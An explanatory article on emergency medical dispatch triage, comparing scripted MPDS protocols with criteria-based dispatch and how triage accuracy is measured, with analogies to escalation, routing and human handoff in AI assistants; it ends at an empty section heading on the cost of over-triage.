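# Designing escalation and handoff in conversational AI: lessons from emergency dispatch triage

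## How does emergency dispatch triage work, and what corresponds to it in an AI assistant?

Emergency medical dispatch is the part of an ambulance service that works by telephone. A call-taker, or dispatcher, questions the caller, judges how urgent the problem is, arranges a suitable response and tells the caller what to do in the meantime. This judgement is a form of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, and it is harder than triage when patients arrive at a hospital because the call-taker cannot see the patient. Fales (2025), in *EMS Dispatch*, a lecture for the doctors who oversee American ambulance services, counts more than 4,600 primary call centres for the US emergency number, 911. They take over 240 million calls a year for police, fire and medical help.

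AI assistants face a version of the same problem. Most requests are routine, but an ordinary answer is not enough when a user who has been asking about painkillers mentions having swallowed thirty of them. Ambulance services have used written rules for such situations since the late 1970s, and researchers have compared the resulting decisions with what crews found on arrival. How much of that experience applies to AI assistants depends on what a dispatch centre does at each step.

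### One call, from pick-up to arrival

Suppose a woman rings because her husband has fallen to the kitchen floor and is jerking. Her call reaches a centre that uses the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), a scripted protocol that the American physician Jeff Clawson began developing in the late 1970s. The call-taker reads out fixed questions in a fixed order, and the answers determine the call's priority.

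The call-taker starts with the address. In the United States the caller's number and approximate position usually appear on the screen, but the call-taker still confirms the location, and if the call is transferred, the second centre must confirm it again. Transfers are common because, by Fales's figures, only about 54% of American centres do their own medical questioning, and the rest transfer the caller to a centre that does. Taking the address early lets an ambulance set off while the questions continue. England has reversed this order. *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2024) describes how call-takers there first ask whether the patient is breathing, whether the patient is awake and whether the breathing is noisy, hoping to find within seconds the people who are close to death.

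In MPDS, this opening stage is called case entry. Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025) listened to recorded calls in Perth, Western Australia, for *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* Case entry there covers the address, the phone number and whether the patient is awake and breathing. If the patient is unconscious and not breathing, the call-taker codes the call as a cardiac arrest without further sorting and goes to resuscitation instructions.

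The husband is breathing, so the call-taker moves on to the chief complaint, the main problem in a few words. MPDS has about 35 complaint categories, each with its own key questions, and seizures are number 12. The seizure questions include whether he is still fitting, whether he is alert and whether he has epilepsy. His wife answers that the jerking stopped and then began again, which is enough to produce a code, 12-D-2, and send an ambulance. Someone other than the call-taker may send it. In Copenhagen, nurses and paramedics question the caller and set the priority while separate logistics staff choose the vehicle, according to *Medical dispatchers' perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls*.

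The call-taker can then stay on the line and give instructions, some of which amount to treatment. Fales lists chest compressions for cardiac arrest, naloxone for an opioid overdose, aspirin for chest pain and help with a birth. These instructions are scripted too. In Carroll County, Georgia, call-takers read them from a card file and do not improvise, according to the county's *Emergency Medical Dispatch*. *Nine golden codes*, a study of helicopter dispatch in the East of England, mentions in passing that call-takers can change the code by hand, as they might if the husband stopped breathing.

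### What a code settles and what it leaves open

In the code 12-D-2, 12 stands for the complaint, D for the level (Delta) and 2 for the finding, here continuous or multiple seizures. The six levels, in order, are Omega, Alpha, Bravo, Charlie, Delta and Echo. *'Blue-lighting' seizure-related needs in care homes*, a study from North West England, gives examples for the seizure protocol. A patient who has stopped seizing and is breathing regularly is coded Alpha. A patient under 35 who is seizing but breathing effectively is coded Bravo, and one who has a focal seizure (confined to part of the brain) and is not alert is coded Charlie.

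In the MPDS textbook, Clawson and Dernocoeur (2001, *Determinant Codes Versus Response*) explain that the letters combine how fast help should travel with how skilled it should be, and are not a scale of severity. A Bravo call typically gets the nearest basic crew, driving "hot" (with lights and sirens), while a Charlie call typically gets an advanced crew, driving "cold" (with the traffic), so the higher letter can bring the slower ambulance. The same symptom can also get a different code depending on the complaint. A diabetic patient who is not alert gets 13-C-2, while a patient who is not alert after a suspected head injury gets 30-D-3, because the second may need a trauma centre quickly.

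Scott and Clawson (2026), in *Does The MPDS Over-Triage?*, divide triage into evaluation, prioritisation and resource allocation, and say that MPDS does only the first two. The local ambulance service decides what to send for each code, since it alone knows what crews it has, how far apart they are and what its politicians have promised. These decisions can differ widely between services, as two of the textbook's examples show.

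| Level | Fire-department service with some paramedic stations | Rural service with a distant helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Nearest vehicle of any kind, hot; advanced crew, hot | Police, on-call crew and back-up crew, all hot |
| Delta | Basic and advanced crews; advanced always hot | Everyone hot; helicopter sets off |
| Charlie | Nearest advanced crew, usually cold; basic ambulance, cold | Crew hot; helicopter on standby |
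| Bravo | Nearest basic crew, usually hot | Crew hot |
| Alpha | Nearest basic ambulance, cold | Crew cold |
| Omega | Referral, for example to a poison centre | None given |

In 2001 MPDS had 296 codes, and the average service used about three different responses for all of them. It now has about 900 codes, or nearly 3,300 with the suffixes that mark details such as a stabbing rather than a shooting. Quebec has gone further than most in keeping the codes but setting its own priorities for them. Its call-takers use the MPDS script, and a provincial table translates each code into a priority from P0, for an immediate threat to life, to P7, for cases that another service could handle. In June 2023 the province changed the priority of 126 codes, moving 102 up and 24 down (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025, *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*).

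Scott and Clawson defend the protocol by arguing that if too many ambulances race to minor complaints, the fault may lie with the local response instead. They have a stake in that answer, since Clawson created MPDS and the article appears in the journal of the organisation that maintains it. The Quebec data support their argument only modestly. The same calls scored a little differently under the provincial priorities than under MPDS's own, but both produced many false alarms. The distinction between protocol and response is still useful, because a service can correct a bad response without changing the protocol's questions.

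Call-takers have some discretion to depart from the protocol. According to the textbook, they may always send more than it recommends, but they may send less only if the patient's symptoms or situation have since improved.

### Guidelines instead of a script

The main alternative is criteria-based dispatch, which gives the call-taker a list of signs of urgency and leaves most of the questioning unscripted. King County, the area around Seattle, wrote its guidelines in 1989 and began using them in 1990. King County's *Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Program* lists Sweden, Norway and Israel among the countries where services have adopted them.

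In King County EMS's *Criteria Based Dispatch* (2004), for example, the call-taker must ask a short set of opening questions, then turn to the card for the complaint and work down its criteria, starting with those that call for paramedics. Using the breathing card, the call-taker sends paramedics to a patient who can speak only in short sentences, but transfers a call about a stuffy nose to a nurse's telephone line. The cards list suggested questions beside the criteria, but asking them is optional. If the caller volunteers one of the criteria, the call-taker should send help at once.

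Dispatchers have more freedom in how they question callers than in the thresholds they apply, which can be exact. For abdominal pain, the card lists four signs of shock: sweating, fainting or nearly fainting on sitting up, pale clammy skin, and nausea. The dispatcher sends paramedics if the patient has three of these signs, or a basic crew with lights and sirens if the patient has one.

*A New Way of 911 Call Taking* (Wunschel and Bodah, 2020), a literature review for the Vera Institute of Justice, describes a criticism of each design. Clawson and colleagues held that guidelines invite unnecessary questions, which take time and reduce accuracy. Critics of MPDS reply that its strict question order can keep a call-taker from asking the most pertinent question when it matters.

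Dispatch centres decide separately who takes the calls. Perth's call-takers read from a script and need no clinical qualifications. Geneva employs nurses and paramedics with at least five years in the field. *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre* (Larribau, Chappuis and colleagues, 2020) describes a hybrid system there. The call-taker picks one of 53 symptoms, of which only 11 have a protocol of their own. For the rest, the call-taker assigns one of five levels based on training and experience.

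Nurses can also work under tight rules. Two Swedish regions, Uppsala and Västmanland, employ dispatch nurses who use rule-based software, in which people have specified in advance which answers lead to which priority. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* explains that the software first checks for threats to life, then records the complaint, then presents a set of questions. The outcome is one of four priorities or a referral to care without an ambulance (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*). Elsewhere in Sweden, operators who need no formal medical education use a criteria-based index after six months of training (*The potential of new prediction models for emergency medical dispatch prioritisation*). A comparison between two dispatch centres may therefore reflect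 differences in staff as much as differences in rules.

### How to score a triage decision

To tell whether a call-taker was right, researchers compare the original judgment with a later, better-informed one, called the reference standard. In Quebec, this was whether the paramedics, after examining the patient, judged the trip to hospital to be time-sensitive. In Geneva, it was a severity scale that crews fill in for the patient's worst moment during the visit. Larribau and colleagues stress that the field has no agreed standard. Scott and Clawson point out a further weakness of any such standard, which is that a patient's condition can change before the crew arrives. Someone who was truly not alert during the call may be sitting up and talking when the crew walks in, and the call then counts as a mistake.

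An invented example shows the arithmetic. Out of 1,000 calls, 100 are urgent by the reference standard.

| | Truly urgent | Truly non-urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated urgent | 90 | 300 | 390 |
| Rated non-urgent | 10 | 600 | 610 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the centre rated urgent, which here is 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it rated non-urgent, which is 600 of 900, or 67%. In the ten missed cases, the patient got a less urgent response than they turned out to need, which is called under-triage. In the 300 false alarms, the response was more urgent than needed, which is called over-triage.

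Those 300 calls give two different over-triage rates, depending on the denominator. Dividing them by all 900 non-urgent calls gives 33%, which is one minus the specificity. Dividing them by all 390 urgent ratings gives 77%, which is one minus the positive predictive value (the share of urgent ratings that prove correct). "False-alarm share" is a clearer name for this second figure. Both figures are correct, since a caller with a minor complaint has a 33% chance of an urgent response, and a crew on an urgent run has a 77% chance of finding that the urgency was unnecessary. The false-alarm share rises as true emergencies become rarer, even if the call-takers are no worse at their job.

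Studies report two different rates as over-triage. The Swiss study *Merger of two dispatch centres* and Larribau and colleagues both divide by all top-priority dispatches. A hospital study, *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, calls one minus specificity the classical definition but uses the other rate. It explains that the hospital admits many people with minor injuries for whom nobody would consider calling the trauma team, and counting them all as correct decisions would have made over-triage look small.

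A paper's formula and its reported figure sometimes disagree. Nicoletta and colleagues define over-triage as false alarms divided by all non-urgent cases, which in their data is 57,484 out of 76,612, or 75.0%. But they report 75.7%, which is the result of dividing by the 75,889 calls that the centre rated urgent. The difference is small because the two groups were almost the same size. In the invented table, the same error would more than double the rate.

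Under-triage has the same ambiguity. The ten missed cases are 10% of urgent patients but 1.6% of patients rated non-urgent, and a centre that wants to look safe will prefer the smaller number. King County adds another meaning with its term "oversend", which means sending an advanced crew to a patient who did not need one. The term refers to the crew's level of skill, not its speed.

### The counterparts in an assistant

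Escalation in an AI assistant is any move from an ordinary reply to a more cautious or better-equipped response. It can happen within the conversation, with the same model still answering. For example, when a user mentions thirty painkillers, the assistant plainly tells them to call emergency services or a poison line immediately, instead of giving more general information about dosage. The closest equivalent in dispatch is a call-taker who stops asking questions and starts giving resuscitation instructions.

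Model routing sends a message or a whole conversation to a different AI model than the one that would otherwise have answered. For example, a fast, cheap model handles small talk until the user writes about wanting to die, and a more capable model writes the next reply. Similarly, an American dispatch centre may transfer a medical caller to another centre that has the right protocols, though the caller can usually tell that someone new has answered.

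A handoff transfers the conversation to a human who takes responsibility for it, as when a health insurer's assistant connects a member with chest pain to the nurse on duty. In emergency dispatch, a handoff occurs when King County transfers a caller to a nurse line, or when an ambulance crew takes over from the call-taker.

The separation between dispatch code and response also has a counterpart in an AI assistant. A classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, may label a message as a possible overdose, but the company that runs the assistant still has to decide what action the label triggers.

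The situations differ in several plain ways:

- A call-taker can send help. An assistant ordinarily has no ambulance to send, and unless its operator has connected it to a staffed service it can only urge the user to contact someone.
- A call-taker usually learns where the patient is. American rules from 2015 called for locating mobile callers to within 50 metres horizontally, with 80% reliability by 2021, and the call-taker asks for the address anyway. An assistant may know no more than the country, and a user who is asked for an address may reasonably wonder why.
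- The caller has already declared an emergency. In half of the 38 English call openings that Kirby and colleagues analysed, callers tried to explain the reason for the call while the call-taker was still on the preliminary questions. People open an assistant to fix a spreadsheet or settle an argument, and the sign of danger may be half a sentence in the middle of something else.
- Dispatch happens in a single call, by voice. The call-taker can hear panic, or ask the caller to bring the phone to the patient and check whether the chest is rising. Text messages to 911 are now widely possible in the United States, though not everywhere. Much of an assistant's traffic is typed, a conversation can stretch over weeks, and the user can close the window at any point without explanation.
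- A crew that reaches the patient finds out whether the call-taker was right. The assistant's operator seldom learns what happened after the last message.

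## Do scripted protocols triage better than a dispatcher's own judgment?

Anyone who designs an escalation system has to decide how much to fix in advance and how much to leave to whoever is handling the conversation. Ambulance services have used both approaches, in the form of scripted protocols and criteria-based dispatch, for more than thirty years. They still do not know which works better, even though they have many recorded calls and their crews see the patient soon afterwards. The research does support some narrower conclusions, which differ for consistency, missed emergencies and false alarms.

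The main systematic review, Bohm and Kurland's *The accuracy of medical dispatch* (2018), found only 18 studies from 2012 to May 2017 that measured how accurately a working dispatch system sorted its calls. Bohm and Kurland rated the evidence very low to low on GRADE, a standard scale for the quality of medical evidence, mainly because nearly all the studies used old records instead of a comparison planned in advance. Thirteen studies each dealt with one kind of emergency, such as stroke or cardiac arrest, and only five tested whether a centre gave the right priority to callers of every kind. The studies differed too much to pool in a meta-analysis.

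A later review by Wenstrup and colleagues (2024) covers only stroke. Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues (2024) report in *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* that the review's main finding was that call-takers recognised 18% to 83% of strokes, depending on the study, with no obvious improvement over recent decades.

### Why the accuracy figures cannot be ranked

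Four of the five general studies in Bohm and Kurland's review seem at first to allow a comparison between scripts and dispatchers' own judgment. One centre used a script, two used criteria-based dispatch, and nurses at the fourth, in Italy, relied on their own experience.

| Place | How call-takers decided | Who counted as truly urgent | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perth | MPDS script | Patients in a time-critical condition when the crew left the scene | 93% | 49% |
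| Switzerland, first study | Criteria-based dispatch | Patients with a high severity score from the crew | 86% | 48% |
| Switzerland, second study | Criteria-based dispatch | Patients with a high severity score from the crew | 87% | 67% |
| Italy | Nurses' experience | Patients who needed a doctor | 78% | 84% |

The researchers counted different patients as urgent, so these figures cannot establish whether the script really catches the most emergencies and the experienced nurses really raise the fewest false alarms, as they appear to. The published rates imply that about 3% of the Perth patients met their study's definition, against about 11% in Italy and 14% in Switzerland. A narrow definition tends to leave the plainest emergencies, which are the easiest to recognise over the phone, and it counts an urgent response to a moderately ill patient as a false alarm. Some of Perth's high sensitivity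 and low specificity would follow from the definition whatever the call-takers did.

Two Swedish studies show how much the definition of a correct priority can change call-takers' measured accuracy. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022) matched call-takers' priorities, on a three-level scale, with the crews' first assessments of the patients. The crews rated patients red (a threat to life), orange (a possible threat to life), yellow (a serious condition that can wait) or green (anything milder). The researchers counted red and orange patients as urgent and accepted only priority 1 as correct for them. By that rule, call-takers working alone had a sensitivity of 54.6% and a specificity of 67.3%. An earlier study by Ek and colleagues had also counted yellow patients as urgent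 and accepted priority 2 as correct, and it reported a sensitivity of around 94%. Applying Ek's rule to the same calls from the newer study gives a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 9.9%.

Measured accuracy also depends on when the patient's condition is judged and on the mix of calls. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* used an injury severity score as its reference standard, which nobody can calculate from a phone call, and found a specificity of 11%. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*, a Finnish study, found that agreement between call-takers and crews varied significantly by type of call, so one centre may score better than another only because it receives more cardiac arrests and fewer dizzy spells.

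Even specialists make mistakes with these figures. Bohm and Kurland give Perth's negative predictive value, the share of lower-priority patients who really were non-urgent, as 0.47%, which would mean that almost everyone in the slower queue was in danger. The other Perth figures imply a value of 99.5%, so the 0.47% must be the share of lower-priority patients who turned out to be urgent. Larribau and colleagues, summarizing the literature on scripts and guidelines together, describe both as moderately sensitive and moderately specific, which is about as much as the figures can support.

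### The London overrides

A better test would keep the centre, the patients and the reference standard the same and vary only who decides. The closest thing to this comes from the London Ambulance Service, where the MPDS software recommends a code and the call-taker can replace it with a higher one. Clawson, Olola and colleagues (2007) took a year of London records and picked out calls that call-takers had raised from the recommended Charlie level to Delta. If call-takers can hear danger that the scripted questions miss, these patients should have been sicker than those whose Charlie code stood. The researchers checked whether each patient was in cardiac arrest and whether the crew "blued in", meaning that they judged the patient ill enough to drive to hospital with lights and sirens. They made the same comparison for calls raised from Delta to Echo.

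The upgraded patients were not measurably sicker. The odds ratio for blue-light runs to hospital between upgraded and ordinary Charlie calls was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 2.33), where 1 would mean no difference. For Delta calls raised to Echo, it was 1.17 (0 to 7.12). For cardiac arrest, both ratios were zero, with upper limits of 41 and 70, presumably because none of the small number of upgraded calls involved a cardiac arrest. Clawson and colleagues concluded that their findings contradicted the belief that call-takers can tell when a patient needs more than the protocol indicates, and that protocol-based call-taking is more accurate and consistent than individual judgment.

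That conclusion is much too strong for the numbers. An interval from 0.34 to 2.33 is compatible with call-takers picking badly, but also with their upgraded patients having more than double the usual odds of a blue-light run. The width of the interval can also be used to estimate roughly how few overrides there were. The squared standard error of a log odds ratio is the sum of the reciprocals of four counts, which here are the upgraded and ordinary calls that did and did not end in a blue-light run. The published interval implies a sum of about 0.24. If there were thousands of ordinary Charlie calls, as a year in London would suggest, they added almost nothing to that sum. The upgraded group must then have been a few dozen calls at most, of which perhaps five or six ended in a blue-light run. A sample that small could have revealed only a very large ability to spot danger.

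The test also compared only upward overrides with the protocol's recommendation, so it doesn't show whether call-takers can recognise a patient who needs less than the protocol recommends, which is where discretion would free up ambulances. Clawson, who created MPDS, co-wrote the paper from the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which maintains the system. Priority Dispatch Corp. (2016) calls him "The Father of Emergency Dispatch" in slides presenting the system. This doesn't make the data wrong, but a larger study by independent researchers would carry more weight.

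Angelo Salvucci, then medical director of two Californian ambulance agencies, nevertheless called the paper good evidence for structured protocols when he reviewed it in HMP Global Learning Network's *Dispatchers vs. MPDS* (2007). He granted that an experienced call-taker might be expected to judge better, but thought that a protocol refined over many years contains the experience of thousands of similar calls. He also pointed to aviation, where strict adherence to protocols works well. This is a sensible argument for scripts, but it doesn't depend on the London data.

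The protocol's own organisation wants to keep overrides, but with limits. IAED Journal's *green vs yellow* advises keeping them rare, letting only call-takers with a thorough knowledge of local resources make them, and recording and reviewing the reason each time. In its example, a man reports a mild headache, which the protocol codes as Alpha, then adds that he has a condition that makes him lose consciousness quickly when this happens. The condition calls for a Charlie response, so a call-taker who went by the headache alone would send too little. A script probably could not list every such remark in advance.

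The two schools have made little effort to learn from each other. Clawson and Dernocoeur state in *The Principles of Emergency Medical Dispatch* that they neither advise nor authorise using the book to teach guideline-based systems.

### A Swedish trial of two decision aids

Torlén Wennlund's group had earlier run a randomised experiment, which is rare in this field. In Torlén, Kurland and colleagues (2017), *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, 53 volunteer call-takers from around Sweden handled simulated emergencies. Trained actors phoned in with stories based on recordings of real calls, covering six common complaints such as chest pain and difficulty breathing, and gave further details only when asked. Each call-taker took 13 calls with one decision aid and 13 with another, in random order. A panel of eight experts had agreed beforehand on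 the right priority for each story under each aid.

The first decision aid was the Medical Index, the criteria-based guideline that most of Sweden used. The call-taker chooses one of 30 complaint chapters, finds the description that fits and assigns one of three priorities. The second, RETTS-A, was a prototype adapted from the colour scale that Swedish ambulance crews and emergency departments use. It is somewhat more mechanical, because the call-taker must first assess breathing and mental state, then choose one or two symptom charts, and the final priority is the most urgent colour from any of these steps. Neither aid is a full script like MPDS, so the trial compares two ways of supporting judgment and does not compare either with fixed questions.

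| | Medical Index | RETTS-A |
|---|---|---|
| Calls given the correct priority | 54% | 48% |
| Calls given too high a priority | 38% | 29% |
| Calls given too low a priority | 6% | 23% |
| Sensitivity for the highest priority | 83% | 54% |

The Medical Index produced the correct priority more often than RETTS-A, but RETTS-A had four levels to the Index's three, which gives a call-taker more ways to be wrong. When Torlén and colleagues merged RETTS-A's top two colours, red and orange, its share of correct priorities rose to 66%, overtaking the Medical Index, which scored 55% on the denominator they used for this comparison. Merging those colours is reasonable, and the same group made it their standard method in the registry study five years later because both colours call for immediate help.

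However, the reversal is less impressive than it looks. The published rates imply that the experts had placed about 69% of the RETTS-A calls in red or orange, but only about 31% of the Medical Index calls in priority 1. A call-taker who gave every caller the top priority would therefore have scored about 69% on the merged version of RETTS-A, slightly better than the volunteers did using the charts. The original result is also flawed, because the volunteers worked with the Medical Index every day and had a median of seven years in the job, but had only some reading material and a half-hour meeting to prepare them for RETTS-A.

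With either aid, trained people chose the wrong priority nearly half the time, even though the guideline was familiar and they could get the relevant facts by asking. With the Medical Index, they mostly erred by setting the priority too high. With RETTS-A, they set it too low much more often. The choice of written guidance can therefore shift the balance between wasted ambulances and missed emergencies, even when the people using it stay the same.

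### Bringing in a nurse

Judgment may deserve more trust when it comes from someone who knows more medicine. Swedish call-takers need no medical training, but they can ask for a registered nurse, who joins the call or advises by chat and then takes responsibility for the priority. Torlén Wennlund and colleagues compared calls with and without this support in the first half of 2015, using the crews' colour assessments as the reference standard. The table below gives their reported totals, sensitivities and specificities, and its last two rows are calculated from their counts.

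| | Call-taker alone | With a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with a usable priority | 22,345 | 1,158 |
| Patients who were truly urgent (red or orange) | 45% | 33% |
| Sensitivity for urgent patients | 54.6% | 29.6% |
| Specificity | 67.3% | 84.8% |
| Red patients who got priority 1 | 66% | 46% |
| Urgent patients who got the lowest priority | 3% | 11% |

Triage was worse on the calls where nurses helped. The nurses missed more than two thirds of the urgent patients and put one urgent patient in nine at the bottom of the queue. But these calls were not assigned at random. Sweden had no rules at the time about when to ask for a nurse, and with 37 nurses to 463 call-takers, nurses helped with about one call in twenty. A call-taker is unlikely to ask for a second opinion about a man who has collapsed and stopped breathing. The calls that reached a nurse were probably those with faint or contradictory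 signs, which would lower anyone's sensitivity.

Torlén Wennlund and colleagues take the fact that both groups had the same five most common complaints as a sign that the callers' conditions were similar. This is weak evidence, since "chest pain" can mean a crushing weight on the chest or a twinge on breathing in. The nurses may have had harder calls. When a call-taker working alone recorded breathing difficulties, the crew agreed 66% of the time, but when a nurse was involved, they agreed only 42% of the time. It seems unlikely that the nurses were poor at recognising breathlessness, so these patients were probably difficult to assess.

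We can also use the counts to measure how well each group told urgent patients from the rest, separately from how readily it used lights and sirens. To do this, we divide the odds that an urgent patient got priority 1 by the odds that a non-urgent patient did. The ratio is 2.5 for call-takers alone and 2.4 with a nurse, so the two groups told patients apart about equally well. But the nurses wanted more evidence before they sent an ambulance with lights and sirens, which avoided some false alarms and missed some emergencies. If the nurses' calls really were harder, doing about as well as the call-takers is a respectable result.

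Other research suggests that the higher threshold extends beyond this sample. Torlén Wennlund and colleagues cite a Swedish study of chest pain by Rawshani and colleagues, in which call-takers with a medical background were more likely to overlook life-threatening cases, while those without one used more ambulances. They also cite a British study by Munro and colleagues, which found that helicopter dispatch became more accurate after non-clinical staff with an extra triage algorithm took on the task. Clinicians may set a higher threshold because they have heard hundreds of people with chest pain who turned out to be fine, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

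The registry data have weaknesses that affect both groups. The crews knew the priority the call-taker had assigned, which may have influenced their assessment. The researchers also left out 3,237 cases in which the crew reported only that they agreed with the call-taker, because it was unclear whether the crew meant the priority or the medical problem. Many of those decisions were presumably correct, so the true rate of agreement was probably higher than the study's 51% for call-takers alone and 42% with a nurse.

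### Consistency

The strongest argument for scripts is consistency, because two callers with the same problem get the same questions and help. Clawson and colleagues claim this advantage for MPDS, but their London study compared groups of patients and never had two call-takers assess the same call. Calls handled without a script provide better evidence.

For *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* (Hardeland, Claesson and colleagues, 2021), researchers listened to recordings of 200 cardiac arrest calls from each of three capitals, all made before anyone had started chest compressions. The three centres used nearly identical versions of the same Norwegian guideline. It directs call-takers to a card for an unconscious patient who is "not breathing normally", but leaves them to find out whether the breathing is normal. How they ask matters because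 people in cardiac arrest often gasp for a while, and a relative who hears "Is he breathing?" may truthfully answer yes.

| | Copenhagen | Stockholm | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about breathing at all | 85% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Asked whether breathing was normal | 34% | 7% | 98% |
| Recognised the cardiac arrest | 71% | 83% | 96% |
| Median time to recognition | 1 min 16 s | 1 min 53 s | 1 min 19 s |
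| Started instructions for resuscitation | 50% | 60% | 80% |

The same written guidance thus produced three different habits. A script that required the question about normal breathing would have removed most of the variation in the second row, if call-takers had followed it. But Oslo achieved nearly perfect uniformity with a paper guideline, about eighteen months after a campaign to improve how its staff handled cardiac arrests. Training and follow-up can evidently produce some of the consistency expected from a script, at least for one question in one kind of call.

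Stockholm's call-takers hardly ever asked whether breathing was normal, yet they recognised more cardiac arrests than Copenhagen's, though more slowly. This complicates the case for the question, but the centres also differed in staffing. Most of Stockholm's call-takers were not nurses, while Copenhagen and Oslo employed only nurses and paramedics. The best-supported argument for fixed wording is that it reduces variation between call-takers. Whether it also helps a centre catch more emergencies depends on whether the scripted question is the right one.

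### Missed emergencies

Heward, Damiani and Hartley-Sharpe, in *Does the use of the Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System affect cardiac arrest detection?*, found that London call-takers correctly identified more cardiac arrests after switching from less structured call-taking to an earlier version of the MPDS script. Identification also rose with compliance, the degree to which call-takers kept to the protocol, which accounted statistically for 65% of the variation in identification. Both could have risen for another reason, such as closer supervision or growing experience, so the correlation does not prove that following the script caused the improvement. But it fits the Oslo result, and it is easy to see why a script would help, since the call-taker only has to establish quickly whether the patient is conscious and breathing.

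Evidence on missed emergencies across all conditions is harder to find, because they are rare and nobody records them as missed. Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues (2014) looked for them in *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch*, which covered three Danish regions with about three quarters of the country's population. Denmark uses criteria-based dispatch, and its call-takers are mainly nurses and paramedics. Over 18 months, the call-takers rated 94,488 callers as not facing an immediate threat to life. Of these callers, 192 died on the same day, and the records were complete enough to judge 152 of the deaths. Three senior anaesthetists from outside the dispatch centres reviewed the charts and listened to the calls to judge whether an ambulance with lights and sirens might have saved each patient.

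They judged no death definitely preventable and 18 potentially preventable, or about one for every 5,200 of these callers. In 13 of the 18, they found that the call-taker had not used the Danish guideline or had used it incorrectly. In one of these 13 cases, a son found his 77-year-old mother on the floor. He told the call-taker that she might have broken her arm, and said twice that she had severe trouble breathing. The call-taker chose the criterion for a possible fracture, the ambulance came without lights and sirens, and the crew found her in cardiac arrest. In the other five cases, the call-taker had acted reasonably on what the caller said. In one, a husband called about his wife's breathing, and the nurse could hear her talking and shouting in the background, which seemed to rule out a life-threatening problem. When the crew arrived, she was blue and struggling for air.

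Andersen and colleagues conclude that closer adherence to the protocol could make dispatch safer, but 13 departures in 18 deaths are hard to interpret without knowing how often call-takers also departed from the guideline in calls that ended well. If they skipped or misused it in 70% of all lower-priority calls, we would expect a departure in about 13 of any 18 calls, and the finding would not link departures to deaths. If they did so in only 10% of calls, it would be strong evidence of a link. The results give the figure only for the 18 potentially preventable deaths, and not for calls that ended well or for the 134 deaths that the panel considered unavoidable. The panel also knew that all these patients had died, and a departure from the guideline is easier to find when reviewers know that something went wrong.

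The sample was also lopsided because it contained only calls that got a slower response. If a call-taker heard something alarming in a caller's voice, ignored the guideline and sent an ambulance at full speed, that call wasn't in the audit, whether or not the decision saved a life. The audit could therefore measure the harm from departing from the guideline, but not the benefit.

The call-taker who handled the case of the woman on the floor seized on the first problem and failed to act on the second, rather than weighing up a recommendation and overruling it. A compulsory question about breathing might have caught the second problem. But 66 of the 152 deaths, the largest group, were categorised as "unclear problem", where a list of criteria helps least. The Oslo dispatchers whom Jamtli and colleagues interviewed describe the same limit. They find a drooping face or a weak arm easy to recognise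 as a stroke, and the guideline useful for it. Many say it helps much less with sudden confusion, dizziness or an old person who is "not himself".

Structured questions probably help dispatchers catch emergencies when a dangerous condition has a few reliable signs and the main risk is that a busy person forgets to ask about them. For vague complaints, these studies give no good reason to prefer a script or free judgment. The time spent assessing the patient may matter more than either. In an earlier study at the same Oslo centre, Jamtli's group found that call-takers had spent a median of only 55 seconds assessing the strokes they failed to recognise, and the interviewed dispatchers say that when the queue is full, they feel pressure to end calls before asking about medical history or medication.

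### False alarms

Jamtli and colleagues interviewed 15 Oslo dispatchers in 2022, 13 nurses and two paramedics. The Norwegian guideline is supposed to support dispatchers' professional judgment, which on paper gives them a great deal of discretion, but many said they follow it to the letter. If a caller mentions something that meets a criterion, they send an ambulance, even when they judge that the patient does not need one.

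The nurses' reasons had little to do with medicine. They had learned in training that they would face a complaint sooner or later, and that they would be safe if they had followed the protocol, which one of them called "your lifeline". Another recalled a supervisor saying that "you don't get any credit for not dispatching an ambulance". Most accepted over-triage as a way to avoid under-triage, and said that managers rarely raised it. A missed stroke can lead to an investigation of a named person, while an unnecessary ambulance run only adds to the statistics. Those incentives turn a guideline into a script, whatever its intended use. Jamtli and colleagues remark that these nurses were using the guideline much as staff without medical training use MPDS.

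This complicates any comparison between the two designs, because a centre that uses criteria-based dispatch may in practice allow very little judgment. It also suggests that the number of false alarms depends heavily on how an organisation treats mistakes. A service that wants dispatchers to use discretion would have to defend those who reasonably decide against sending an ambulance and turn out to be wrong.

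It is unclear whether the dispatchers' private judgment was any good. They believed that some of the ambulances were unnecessary, but they also said that they seldom find out what was wrong with a patient, and the centre had stopped the yearly review of recorded calls that used to give them some feedback. They therefore had little chance to discover whether their hunches were sound. None of the studies here ran a fair test, in which dispatchers would write down their own priority before seeing the protocol's, the protocol would decide the response, and researchers would later compare both priorities with what the crew found. This would test dispatchers' judgment when they thought a call deserved a lower priority than the protocol gave it, as well as a higher one, without putting patients at risk.

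The nurse-supported calls in Sweden are the nearest substitute, although every call in that study led to an ambulance, so the data can't show whether nurses avoid sending unnecessary ones. When a nurse was involved, 15% of non-urgent patients got priority 1, which means lights and sirens, compared with 33% when the call-taker decided alone. The overall share of calls given too high a priority was 26% in both groups, because more of the mildest patients got priority 2 instead of priority 3 when a nurse was involved. Calls with a nurse also had more missed emergencies, since the nurses had a higher threshold for urgency but were no better at telling urgent patients from non-urgent ones. More discretion might therefore reduce false alarms at the highest priority, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a needless urgent run does compared with a late ambulance.

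## What does over-triage cost, and how much of it is worth accepting?

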